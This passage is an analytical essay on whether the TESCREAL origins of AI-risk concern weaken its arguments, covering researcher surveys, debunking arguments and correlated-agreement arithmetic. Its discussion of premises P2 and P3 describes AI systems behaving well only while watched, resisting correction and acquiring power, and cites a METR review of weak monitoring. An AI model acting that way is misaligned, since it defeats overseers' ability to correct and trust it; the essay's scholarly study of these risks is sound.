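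All three used platforms the movement had built. Russell and Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in March 2023. That May, all three signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded within two weeks. The scientists were already worried before they signed, and the movement helped their warnings reach more people.

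### What surveys of researchers show

The views of three famous men don't show what thousands of others think. Bostrom's own institute ran one of the first surveys that tried to find out. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. The largest group of respondents, 72 people, had attended conferences on AGI, a series that Goertzel helped to found. Respondents put the chance that superintelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly at about one in three. Given that sample, the result is better evidence of what people close to the movement thought than of what AI researchers in general thought.

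AI Impacts, a project with roots in Yudkowsky's institute, surveyed a much wider group in 2023. It invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues, and 2,778 took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results for one version of the main question, which 1,321 people answered. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe was 5 per cent. A minority who gave very high probabilities raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

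Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many of them took the "AI-doomer" point of view (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). His complaint is reasonable, because a person who has never considered extinction may write down 5 per cent to avoid writing zero. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in a reply to AlexChalk in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In November 2026 researchers were still using the 2023 figures as their benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares them with the answers of 241 AI models, but this adds little, since the models learned from what people had already written.

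In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London avoided the problem by not mentioning extinction. In the summer of 2024, they emailed almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers, left a blank space for the one thing that worried them most, and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3 per cent wrote about existential risk, while 11 per cent wrote about malicious use and 9 per cent about misinformation. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, and 1 per cent the loss of human agency, so at most about 8 per cent raised the concern in its broadest form.

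The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. Together they suggest that many researchers take the danger seriously when asked about it, but that few think about it unprompted. If the TESCREAL ideologies shaped the thinking of everyone in AI, as Torres suspects they do among tech leaders, one would expect more than 3 per cent of researchers to bring up extinction themselves.

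Another of the London results partly supports Torres. Half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than the doubters to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1 per cent) and to want AI developed as quickly as possible. So the hope and the fear go with the same belief, much as Gebru and Torres say. But that belief is about what engineers will achieve, and O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask about living for ever or settling space.

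Experts who discuss the risks at length give higher probabilities for less extreme disasters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 people in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. For 18 of 24 risks, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10 per cent if nobody took further precautions. "Catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or losses of $100 billion, far short of extinction. The panel rated dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers as the two most severe risks, level with each other. Gebru and Torres also complain about this competition.

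Some people inside the companies are much more pessimistic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects their statements. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, so his concern has a documented link to the bundle. But these people chose to speak up, and volunteers can differ enormously from everyone else. For example, organisers at Harvard put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a public event on AI risk, and the median answer before the event began was about 50 per cent.

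### Does reading about the danger cause the worry?

If concern spreads through the movement's writings, people who know those writings should be more worried. Severin Field, a researcher on an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, set out to check. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and got 111 replies. Only 21 per cent said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" (P3) well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (The abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.)

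The people who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent (0.23 squared) of the variation in opinion. The gap was larger on some questions. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise machines more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

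Field suggests that sceptics may simply not know the literature. The worry could equally have come first, since people tend to read about things they fear. Expecting AGI soon could also lead someone both to worry and to read. About a tenth of Field's respondents were professional safety researchers, most of them from the same fellowship, who know the terms because of their jobs and probably took those jobs because they were worried. Their answers could account for much of the small correlation even if nobody had changed their mind.

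Field ran an experiment, which is the right way to separate these possibilities. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned short texts. One was by Russell, two others warned of technological dangers, and the fourth was a news story that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. But only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The experiment also tested just five minutes of reading, which is very different from spending years on LessWrong.

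One of Field's results supports the critics of the TESCREAL thesis. Although most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Some had presumably come across the idea in films such as *The Terminator*, but many AI researchers seem to accept something close to P3 without having studied the movement's version of it.

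Surveying the same people repeatedly could show whether their reading usually came before their worry. The Forecasting Research Institute started such a panel in June 2025, and its members had completed three rounds by that autumn, spending a median of 44 minutes on each, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends the method because it tracks how individuals change their minds. The organisers would also need to ask members every year what they had read and how likely they thought extinction was. Hinton and Bengio would have looked very unusual in such data, because they had years of exposure without concern and then suddenly became worried in 2023.

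### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company." The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark and Judea Pearl, who won a Turing Award for his work on cause and effect. The Center counted more than a thousand signers within a week.

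The ties between the Center and Anthropic would not lead one to expect this. Open Philanthropy has funded the Center, Open Philanthropy's main donor was one of Anthropic's first investors, and Amodei signed the Center's statement on extinction in 2023. Torres could call it another quarrel within the same movement, and between Tegmark and Amodei perhaps it is. But Pearl made his name in computer science and Pinker in psychology, and Pinker has argued for years that fears of an AI apocalypse are fanciful, so he must have signed for some reason other than sharing the Center's fear.

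People can sign such a statement for opposite reasons. A safety researcher may think Anthropic is about to build something it can't control, while an accelerationist may think the company talks about danger to burden its competitors with rules. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many people accept P1 to P4, but better evidence that you can no longer tell from someone's position on Anthropic which movement they came from, if any. Gebru also distrusts the company, but she thinks its leaders exaggerate what their systems can do, while the safety researchers who signed fear that the leaders' claims are accurate.

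## Does a tainted or shared origin weaken the arguments?

Even if Gebru and Torres were right about every link, and the fear of AI catastrophe ran in an unbroken line from Galton through the Extropians to the people who now run Anthropic, the fear could still be justified. Both sides of the TESCREAL debate tend to conflate whether such an origin discredits an argument, one person's belief in its conclusion, or the weight of many people agreeing about it. An argument's origin doesn't affect whether it is sound. Whether a believer should reconsider depends on how they came to believe. A shared origin does most to weaken agreement as evidence, and some simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much.

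### What Gebru and Torres infer

Neither Gebru nor Torres argues that AI must be safe because the people who fear it have eugenicists among their intellectual ancestors. In fact, Torres expects the AGI race to end very badly for our species and wants AI research to stop. DAIR's page about their paper describes its subject as the "normative framework" behind the goal of building AGI, which means the values that make people want it. History is a sensible way to find out why people want AGI, but someone can want it for terrible reasons and still be right that it might kill everyone.

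Gebru and Torres mostly draw conclusions about what the TESCREAL bundle will lead to. Truthdig's notice for a live event with both of them, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, advertises an explanation of why this "neo-eugenic vision of techno-utopia could be profoundly dangerous." In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres reasons that if the end is paradise and the end can justify the means, it's hard to see what would be ruled out.

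Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, argues that critics like Nietzsche and the feminist legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon used history to reveal what our ideas do in the world and what we might do with them, as well as to show that certain beliefs are unjustified. Revealing what ideas do is a respectable use of history, and Gebru and Torres are doing it when they say that talk of extinction helps companies pose as guardians of humanity. Their point could be true even if extinction is a real possibility.

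But a claim about effects needs evidence of effects, and Brennan thinks Torres has found very little. Torres's example of an "evil" organisation where effective altruists encourage one another to work is the trading firm Jane Street. Brennan considers it useless at worst, and 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against taking harmful jobs. Sam Bankman-Fried is a harder case for Brennan, because he worked at Jane Street and went on to commit an enormous fraud. Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned it and that every large movement contains some people who do evil. That is true, but we can't learn from it, or from anything about Galton, whether effective altruism produces more of them than, say, banking does.

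Some researchers on the ethics side draw a stronger conclusion. Bristow and colleagues report that they think these ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on AI alignment. Challenging the work's moral legitimacy takes different evidence from challenging its intellectual legitimacy. A university might reasonably refuse money from a donor with eugenic views on moral grounds, however good the research. To damage the intellectual legitimacy of the research, someone would have to show that the donor's views had affected the results.

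### The genetic fallacy and its limits

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) uses the example of a belief that a cat is on a mat. If the cat is there, the belief is true, whether the believer is a priest or a convict, and whether the belief came from looking at the mat or from a blow to the head.

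In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a closely related distinction between the "context of discovery", how somebody thought of a theory, and the "context of justification", whether there is good reason to accept it. According to Srinivasan, he seems to have wanted an answer to the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his. He had lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and wrote the book that made this distinction in Istanbul. As Srinivasan points out, if Reichenbach was right, this history has no bearing on whether his distinction is any good. But it is a reminder of the harm that can follow when people judge theories by their origins.

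Klement thinks the textbooks overstate the rule. Some ways of forming beliefs are reliable, so we can support a belief by showing that it came from one of them. If someone with good eyesight saw the cat on the mat in daylight from a few feet away, the cat is very probably there. It is much harder to use a belief's origin to show that the belief is false. A person who consults a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, has no good reason to believe the answer, but the answer isn't likely to be false, because the toy is right about half the time. To infer that a belief is false, we need a source that is wrong more often than right. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare, though he allows that teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe could be an example.

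So anyone who infers from the TESCREAL genealogy that P1 to P4 are false has to show that transhumanists are anti-reliable about machines. Their record is mixed, and people who were reliably wrong about computers would have a worse one. Vinge predicted in 1993 that superintelligence would arrive within thirty years, and it did not. But Legg and Yudkowsky took AGI seriously around 2000, when doing so could ruin a researcher's reputation, and some of the world's largest companies now pursue it as a business.

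Klement also describes a type of argument that facts about a belief's origin can defeat. Writing in 2002, he imagines being sure that the next summer Olympics will be in Athens without remembering how he learned it. He might reason that he doesn't form beliefs like this at random, so he probably read it in a newspaper, and it is probably true. He would be inferring that his belief is true from the best explanation of why he holds it. Somebody could then offer a better explanation, for example that he had once speculated about likely host cities and forgotten he was guessing. The Olympics might still be in Athens, but he would have lost his reason for thinking so.

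Many public warnings about AI rely on the authority of the people giving them. The sentence about extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023 contained no argument, and people took notice because of who had signed it. If Hinton, Bengio and Russell are frightened, the best explanation seems to be that they understand something about the technology that the rest of us don't. A critic who replies that the signatories picked up their fear from a Silicon Valley religion is offering a rival explanation. The history of those three men suggests that this explanation is mostly wrong, but offering it is not a fallacy. It would be a fallacy to give the same reply to someone who had set out P1 to P4 with reasons for each.

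### The debunking argument

A more careful critic might argue that people aren't justified in believing the premises, without taking a position on whether the premises are true. Srinivasan (2015), in *Genealogy of Belief*, defines a genealogical debunking argument as one that moves from a premise about the causes of our beliefs to a negative conclusion about their "epistemic standing", roughly whether we are justified in holding them. One of her examples in the later paper comes from the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who said about 2,500 years ago that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. The Greeks gave their gods human bodies because they had human bodies, and would presumably have done so whatever the gods were like.

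Srinivasan calls this problem "alethic indifference", from the Greek word for truth. A belief has this problem if we have no independent reason to expect its cause to lead people to the truth on that subject. A debunking argument against concern about AI risk might go as follows.

1. People who worry about AI catastrophe do so because of the TESCREAL movements.
2. Those movements would have made them worry whether or not the danger was real.
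3. If a belief has a cause like that, and the believer has no other support for it, the belief is unjustified.
4. People who worry about AI catastrophe have no other support.
5. So their worry is unjustified.

Even if all this is right, it shows only that these people have no good reason to expect AI to kill everyone, and AI might still do so.

The first step is true of some people and false of others. It is true of the investor Jaan Tallinn, who learned of the danger from Yudkowsky's essays, but not of Hinton, who had known about the argument for years and changed his mind because of what language models could do. The word "because" in this step is also ambiguous. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a man called Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory is both a cause of his belief and a good reason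 for it. Similarly, Bengio's worry comes partly from Russell's book, which is full of arguments. If those arguments are good, their influence on him is not suspicious.

Torres's work suggests the hope of utopia as a mechanism for the second step. Wishful thinking is a standard example of an unreliable way to form beliefs, but someone who badly wants a posthuman paradise has a motive to believe that AGI is coming soon *and that it will be kind*. This explains P1 well, and it explains why the young Yudkowsky believed both things. It can't explain why he later gave up the second belief, which he had strong emotional reasons to keep.

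People can also have self-serving reasons to believe in doom. It is flattering to be one of the few who can see a danger, and the staff of an institute set up to prevent a catastrophe have an interest in the threat being real. It is fair to suspect these motives in anyone who raises alarms for a living, including people who track asteroids, but nobody concludes from this that asteroids are harmless.

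### Cohen, the puppy and the third step

Philosophers argue most about the third step. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school more or less on a whim. Cohen later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. This is the distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean ("bachelors are unmarried") and those that depend on the facts. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

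Vavova imagines an experiment to find out when this sort of discovery should trouble us. You watch a short video and then read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. The data convince you, so you buy your grandmother a puppy, even though she hates animals. The experimenters then email you to say that, for half of the participants, the video contained subliminal cues that primed them to find the data compelling. They can't tell you which half you were in.

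You can't argue that because pet therapy works and you believe it does, you must have escaped the priming. That argument assumes the belief it is meant to defend. Yet the experimenter can reasonably make the same argument. She may once have been primed too, but she has no particular reason to think so, whereas you have just learned that there is a 50 per cent chance you were.

Vavova builds a principle on this difference. If you have good reason to think you are mistaken, and that reason doesn't depend on the disputed belief or your evidence for it, you should adjust your confidence accordingly. She rejects the stricter principle that people must first establish their own reliability. White had objected that this requirement leads to scepticism about nearly everything, because nobody can set aside all their beliefs at once to check them. Vavova agrees, but says her own principle avoids the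 problem because it applies only when there is positive evidence of error.

White also suspects that Cohen should really be bothered by how many clever people at Harvard disagreed with him, and that where he went to university is only how he learned of the disagreement. Vavova answers that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody, his subjects would have reason to doubt their beliefs even though nobody disagreed with them. She seems right about the dictator. But if White is right about ordinary cases, the seven ideologies hardly matter here. People who worry about AI should instead be troubled that many well-informed researchers don't, and they knew that long before the term "TESCREAL" was coined.

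Srinivasan doubts that any principle lets a debunker discredit a belief by pointing to its origin. She imagines a critic who says that her feminism is the product of left-wing indoctrination and that she would have believed something else with a different education. The critic describes her method as believing what she was taught, while she describes it as reflecting on women's experience with the help of feminist theory. We can't choose between the two descriptions without first deciding whether feminists are right, which was the original question.

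The same quarrel occurs over AI. A critic will say that a worried programmer believes whatever people on LessWrong believe, and the programmer will say that he thought about what a machine with a goal would do. Which description is plausible depends on whether the reasoning behind P3 is sound, and we can't settle that by looking at the history. Srinivasan adds that a debunker's own principles have causes too. The principle she finds most promising is that we don't know something if our method could easily have led us to a false belief, and she notes that philosophers who trained recently at Oxford are especially likely to accept it.

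Srinivasan's objection is serious, but Vavova's principle still applies when we can look for evidence of distortion without taking sides about AI. Suppose a student takes an AI safety course that effective altruists pay for, taught by a charismatic teacher, and is terrified by the end of term. This could be an example of the "guru effect" Vavova mentions, in which students pick up the opinions of a charismatic adviser. To check, one could give the same reading list to similar students elsewhere, with a dull teacher. If most of them were not worried, the first student would be in Cohen's position and should become less confident. If they were just as frightened, the teacher made no difference to the first student's fear.

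Most believers have no such comparison to go on. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that the person then has a practical reason to do something about the worry. For someone who learned about AI risk from LessWrong, the obvious response is to consider how plausible each premise would seem if no transhumanist had ever endorsed it.

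### The premises without their authors

P1, that people can build machines more capable than themselves, is the premise a longing for the Singularity would be most likely to distort. Grba argues that nobody knows whether computers can reproduce human intelligence, so Bostrom's superintelligence "remains a mere assumption." That was reasonable to say in 2014, but the nearest part of P1 can now be checked against what machines do.

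The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients once paid people to do. Evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

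This is not yet P1, because the person still did better on most of the projects, and freelance work is only part of what people can do. But the index doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence, psychometric or otherwise, because it only measures whether the work is good enough. A critic could point out that the Center for AI Safety helped to create the index and that Anthropic has deep roots in effective altruism. That would matter if we had to take their word for what intelligence is, but anyone can look at the finished projects. People who believed P1 in 2001 because Kurzweil had excited them may have been unjustified, but someone who believes it now can give reasons unrelated to him.

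P2, that the machines' goals may differ from ours, is harder to test, because a model that behaves well might have good goals or might only be behaving well while people are watching. The best recent evidence is an October 2026 review by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim is correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training in good behaviour. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

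P2 is only the claim that the goals *may* differ, and METR's finding supports that modest claim. One of the leading companies could not show an outside reviewer that its models had the goals it intended, though this doesn't show that the models had bad goals. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which has close ties to effective altruism, so METR's opinion is not independent of the movement. But if METR had simply been repeating the movement's fears, it would probably have called the present risk high.

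P3, that such a machine would gain by resisting correction and acquiring power, owes more to transhumanists than the other three premises do, at least in its general form. It is also the easiest for an outsider to assess, because it is an argument about means and ends. In Bostrom's version, the machine seeks power only as a means to whatever purpose it already has. Grba tries to assess this reasoning but mistakenly objects that software designed to pursue a set goal would have no reason to invent the concept of domination and adopt it as its "ultimate purpose." Thorstad argues much more convincingly, and without relying on anyone's biography, that P3 doesn't establish that a machine would go as far as disempowering humanity.

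METR's review also bears on P3. If a machine would gain by resisting correction, we would expect to be safe while it is too weak to succeed, and METR found that weakness is the main thing protecting us. Its reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. This doesn't show that current models want power, but it does mean that weakness protects us less as models score higher on tests like the Remote Labor Index.

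The possibility in P4 is easier to support than any particular probability. If P1 to P3 are true, it follows fairly easily that machines we can't correct *could* cause extinction or permanent loss of control. The percentages people attach to this outcome do not follow from anything. When a safety researcher puts the chance at 10 per cent and a friend puts it at 50, neither can show the other a calculation that settles it, so they are likely to be swayed by the numbers they hear around them. A guru effect would distort these estimates more than the rest of the argument. People who find that their estimate is close to the average for their social circle have a good reason, in Vavova's sense, to be less confident in it.

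P5, the priority claim, is the most vulnerable of the five to objections about its origin. It depends on the principle that a life counts equally whenever it is lived, and that it is therefore very bad if trillions of possible people never exist. No experiment can test this. Philosophers who defend such principles ultimately rely on their intuitions about cases like Parfit's two wars. According to Klement, if someone accepts a moral theory because it best explains why they have certain intuitions, a critic may properly offer another explanation, such as their culture or their place in history.

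The rival explanation is that Parfit, Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill and Greaves all worked at Oxford, several of them in the same few buildings, and that people drawn to multiplying very large numbers by very small ones were more likely to stay in the conversation. Cohen's own situation was similar. Srinivasan thinks that anyone who resists a genealogical critic is under pressure to claim "genealogical luck", meaning that their particular history happened to lead them to the truth. MacAskill thought Ord was insane to worry about extinction when they met in the graveyard, but later came round. To be confident of P5, he has to think he was very lucky to have gone to that meeting.

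But the intuition that only present people matter also has a history, and so does the feeling that enormous numbers should be ignored. Someone who cites P5's Oxford origins against it therefore can't treat the opposite view as free of influence. The right response is probably to be much less sure whether P5 is true or false. That makes P5 a weak basis for telling a government or a charity to neglect everything else, though the other four premises don't depend on it.

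### The sceptics' family tree

People who dismiss AI catastrophe also got their views from somewhere. Bristow and colleagues trace the AI ethics camp to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, science and technology studies, and critical theory. Researchers from these traditions see AI's harms as symptoms of existing prejudice and inequality, and tend to regard recent claims about what AI can do as hype. Someone with that training would probably doubt predictions of superintelligence whether or not they were correct. Other sceptics have a more obvious motive, because they invest in AI companies or build their products.

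So one can make the same five-step debunking argument against a sceptic: they doubt the danger because of their training in critical theory, that training would have made them doubt it whether or not it was real, and therefore their doubt is unjustified. Few sceptics would be persuaded. They would answer that they have reasons, such as the lack of any clear account of how an AI would kill everyone, and that their critics should discuss those. This is a good answer, and people who worry about AI are entitled to give it too.

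Vavova's principle also applies to both sides. Bristow and colleagues mention critics who called large language models "spicy autocorrect." These models now match professionals on two in five freelance projects, which a kind of autocorrect would not do, so those critics have independent evidence that their usual way of judging AI's abilities misled them. They should be less confident the next time they judge those abilities. They have no similar reason to doubt their findings about discrimination, where their methods have a much better record.

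### How much is agreement worth?

A shared origin does the most to weaken arguments that rely on how many people agree. Thousands of people have signed open letters about AI, and likelihood ratios can measure how much stronger that evidence is than a single signature. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on the claim, and a higher ratio means it supports the claim.

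Take a careful person who would come to believe in the danger with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.2 if it weren't. Learning that this person believes in it has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Now take a member of a group in which half the people would believe in the danger regardless of the facts, because of what their friends think or what they hope for, and the other half are as careful as the first person. (All these numbers are made up.)

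- If the danger is real, the member believes in it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.
- If it isn't, the member believes in it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5.

If you first thought the danger had a 10 per cent chance of being real, your odds were 1 to 9. The careful person's opinion would raise them to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent, and the group member's only to 1.5 to 9, or about 14 per cent. This assumes you can't tell which half of the group the member belongs to, but often you have some evidence. Karnofsky, for example, spent years arguing against the people he eventually joined, which makes it unlikely that he would have believed them whatever the facts.

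The ratio has fallen a long way but is still above 1. If nine-tenths of the group would believe regardless, it would be 0.98 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.07, which is very weak evidence of danger but still isn't evidence that AI is safe. For the ratio to fall below 1, people would have to be more likely to believe in the danger when it wasn't real than when it was, like Klement's contrary teenagers. Normally, a TESCREAL origin could at most make a believer's opinion worthless as evidence.

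On the same numbers, a dissenter's doubt is as strong evidence as a careful outsider's. A member of this group doubts the danger with probability 0.1 if it is real and 0.4 if it isn't. For the outsider the figures are 0.2 and 0.8, so the ratio is one to four in both cases. The ratios match because only members who were paying attention to the facts ever leave the consensus. When Goertzel rejected the "Scary Idea" after working for Yudkowsky's institute, that was as good a reason for doubt as if an equally careful stranger had rejected it. Likewise, in a group where half the members would dismiss the danger whatever the facts, a member who starts to fear it is as strong evidence for the danger as a fearful outsider, with a ratio of four to one.

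This calculation concerns one person at a time. The average of many people's estimates is more reliable if their mistakes are independent. If 100 people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, and most of the errors cancel out. But if they have all read the same misleading pamphlet about oxen, it pushes all their guesses in the same direction, and averaging can't remove that error.

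Statisticians measure this with the correlation between two people's errors, ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When *n* people are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3. If each person's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of 100 independent estimates would be off by about 1 point, but the average of these would be off by about 5.5.

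| People | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.3 | Worth, if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

However large a group gets, its agreement can never provide more evidence than the agreement of 1 ÷ ρ independent people, where ρ is the correlation between its members' errors. A petition with a thousand signatures from one community is therefore hardly stronger evidence than a petition with a hundred.

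Bristow and colleagues record a complaint from researchers on the ethics side that people in AI alignment come from a narrow range of universities and backgrounds, and so have the same blind spots. This amounts to saying that ρ is high, which may well be right. It would also be high for the ethics side, to the extent that its members share the same training.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally reliable and that every pair of people has equally correlated errors, but reliability varies, and two colleagues in Berkeley will have more closely related errors than either has with a professor in Montreal. It also assumes that the errors average out to zero over all the groups one might have asked. If a movement's founders tended to exaggerate, and everybody learned from them, the true position could be worse than the table suggests. Nobody knows the value of ρ for people who worry about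 AI. One could roughly estimate it from questions whose answers are now known, such as forecasts of last year's benchmark scores, by checking whether people from the movement tended to miss in the same direction.

People who got a belief from the same source can also all be right. Nearly all mathematicians believe that there are infinitely many prime numbers because they learned the same proof, which is more than 2,000 years old. The proof is an excellent reason for their belief, and their agreement adds very little to it. Likewise, if the case for P2 and P3 is as good as its defenders think, then thousands of people who learned it from Bostrom's book are right for a good reason, though their number doesn't show whether the case is that good.

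Someone who wants to learn from other people's opinions should consult people outside a community rather than more people within it. If members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 100 members provide as much evidence as 3.26 independent people, and 200 provide as much as 3.29. One equally reliable outsider, whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would add the equivalent of one more independent person. Hinton is about as close to such an outsider as anyone famous in this debate, and even he had been at a meeting with Bostrom by 2015.
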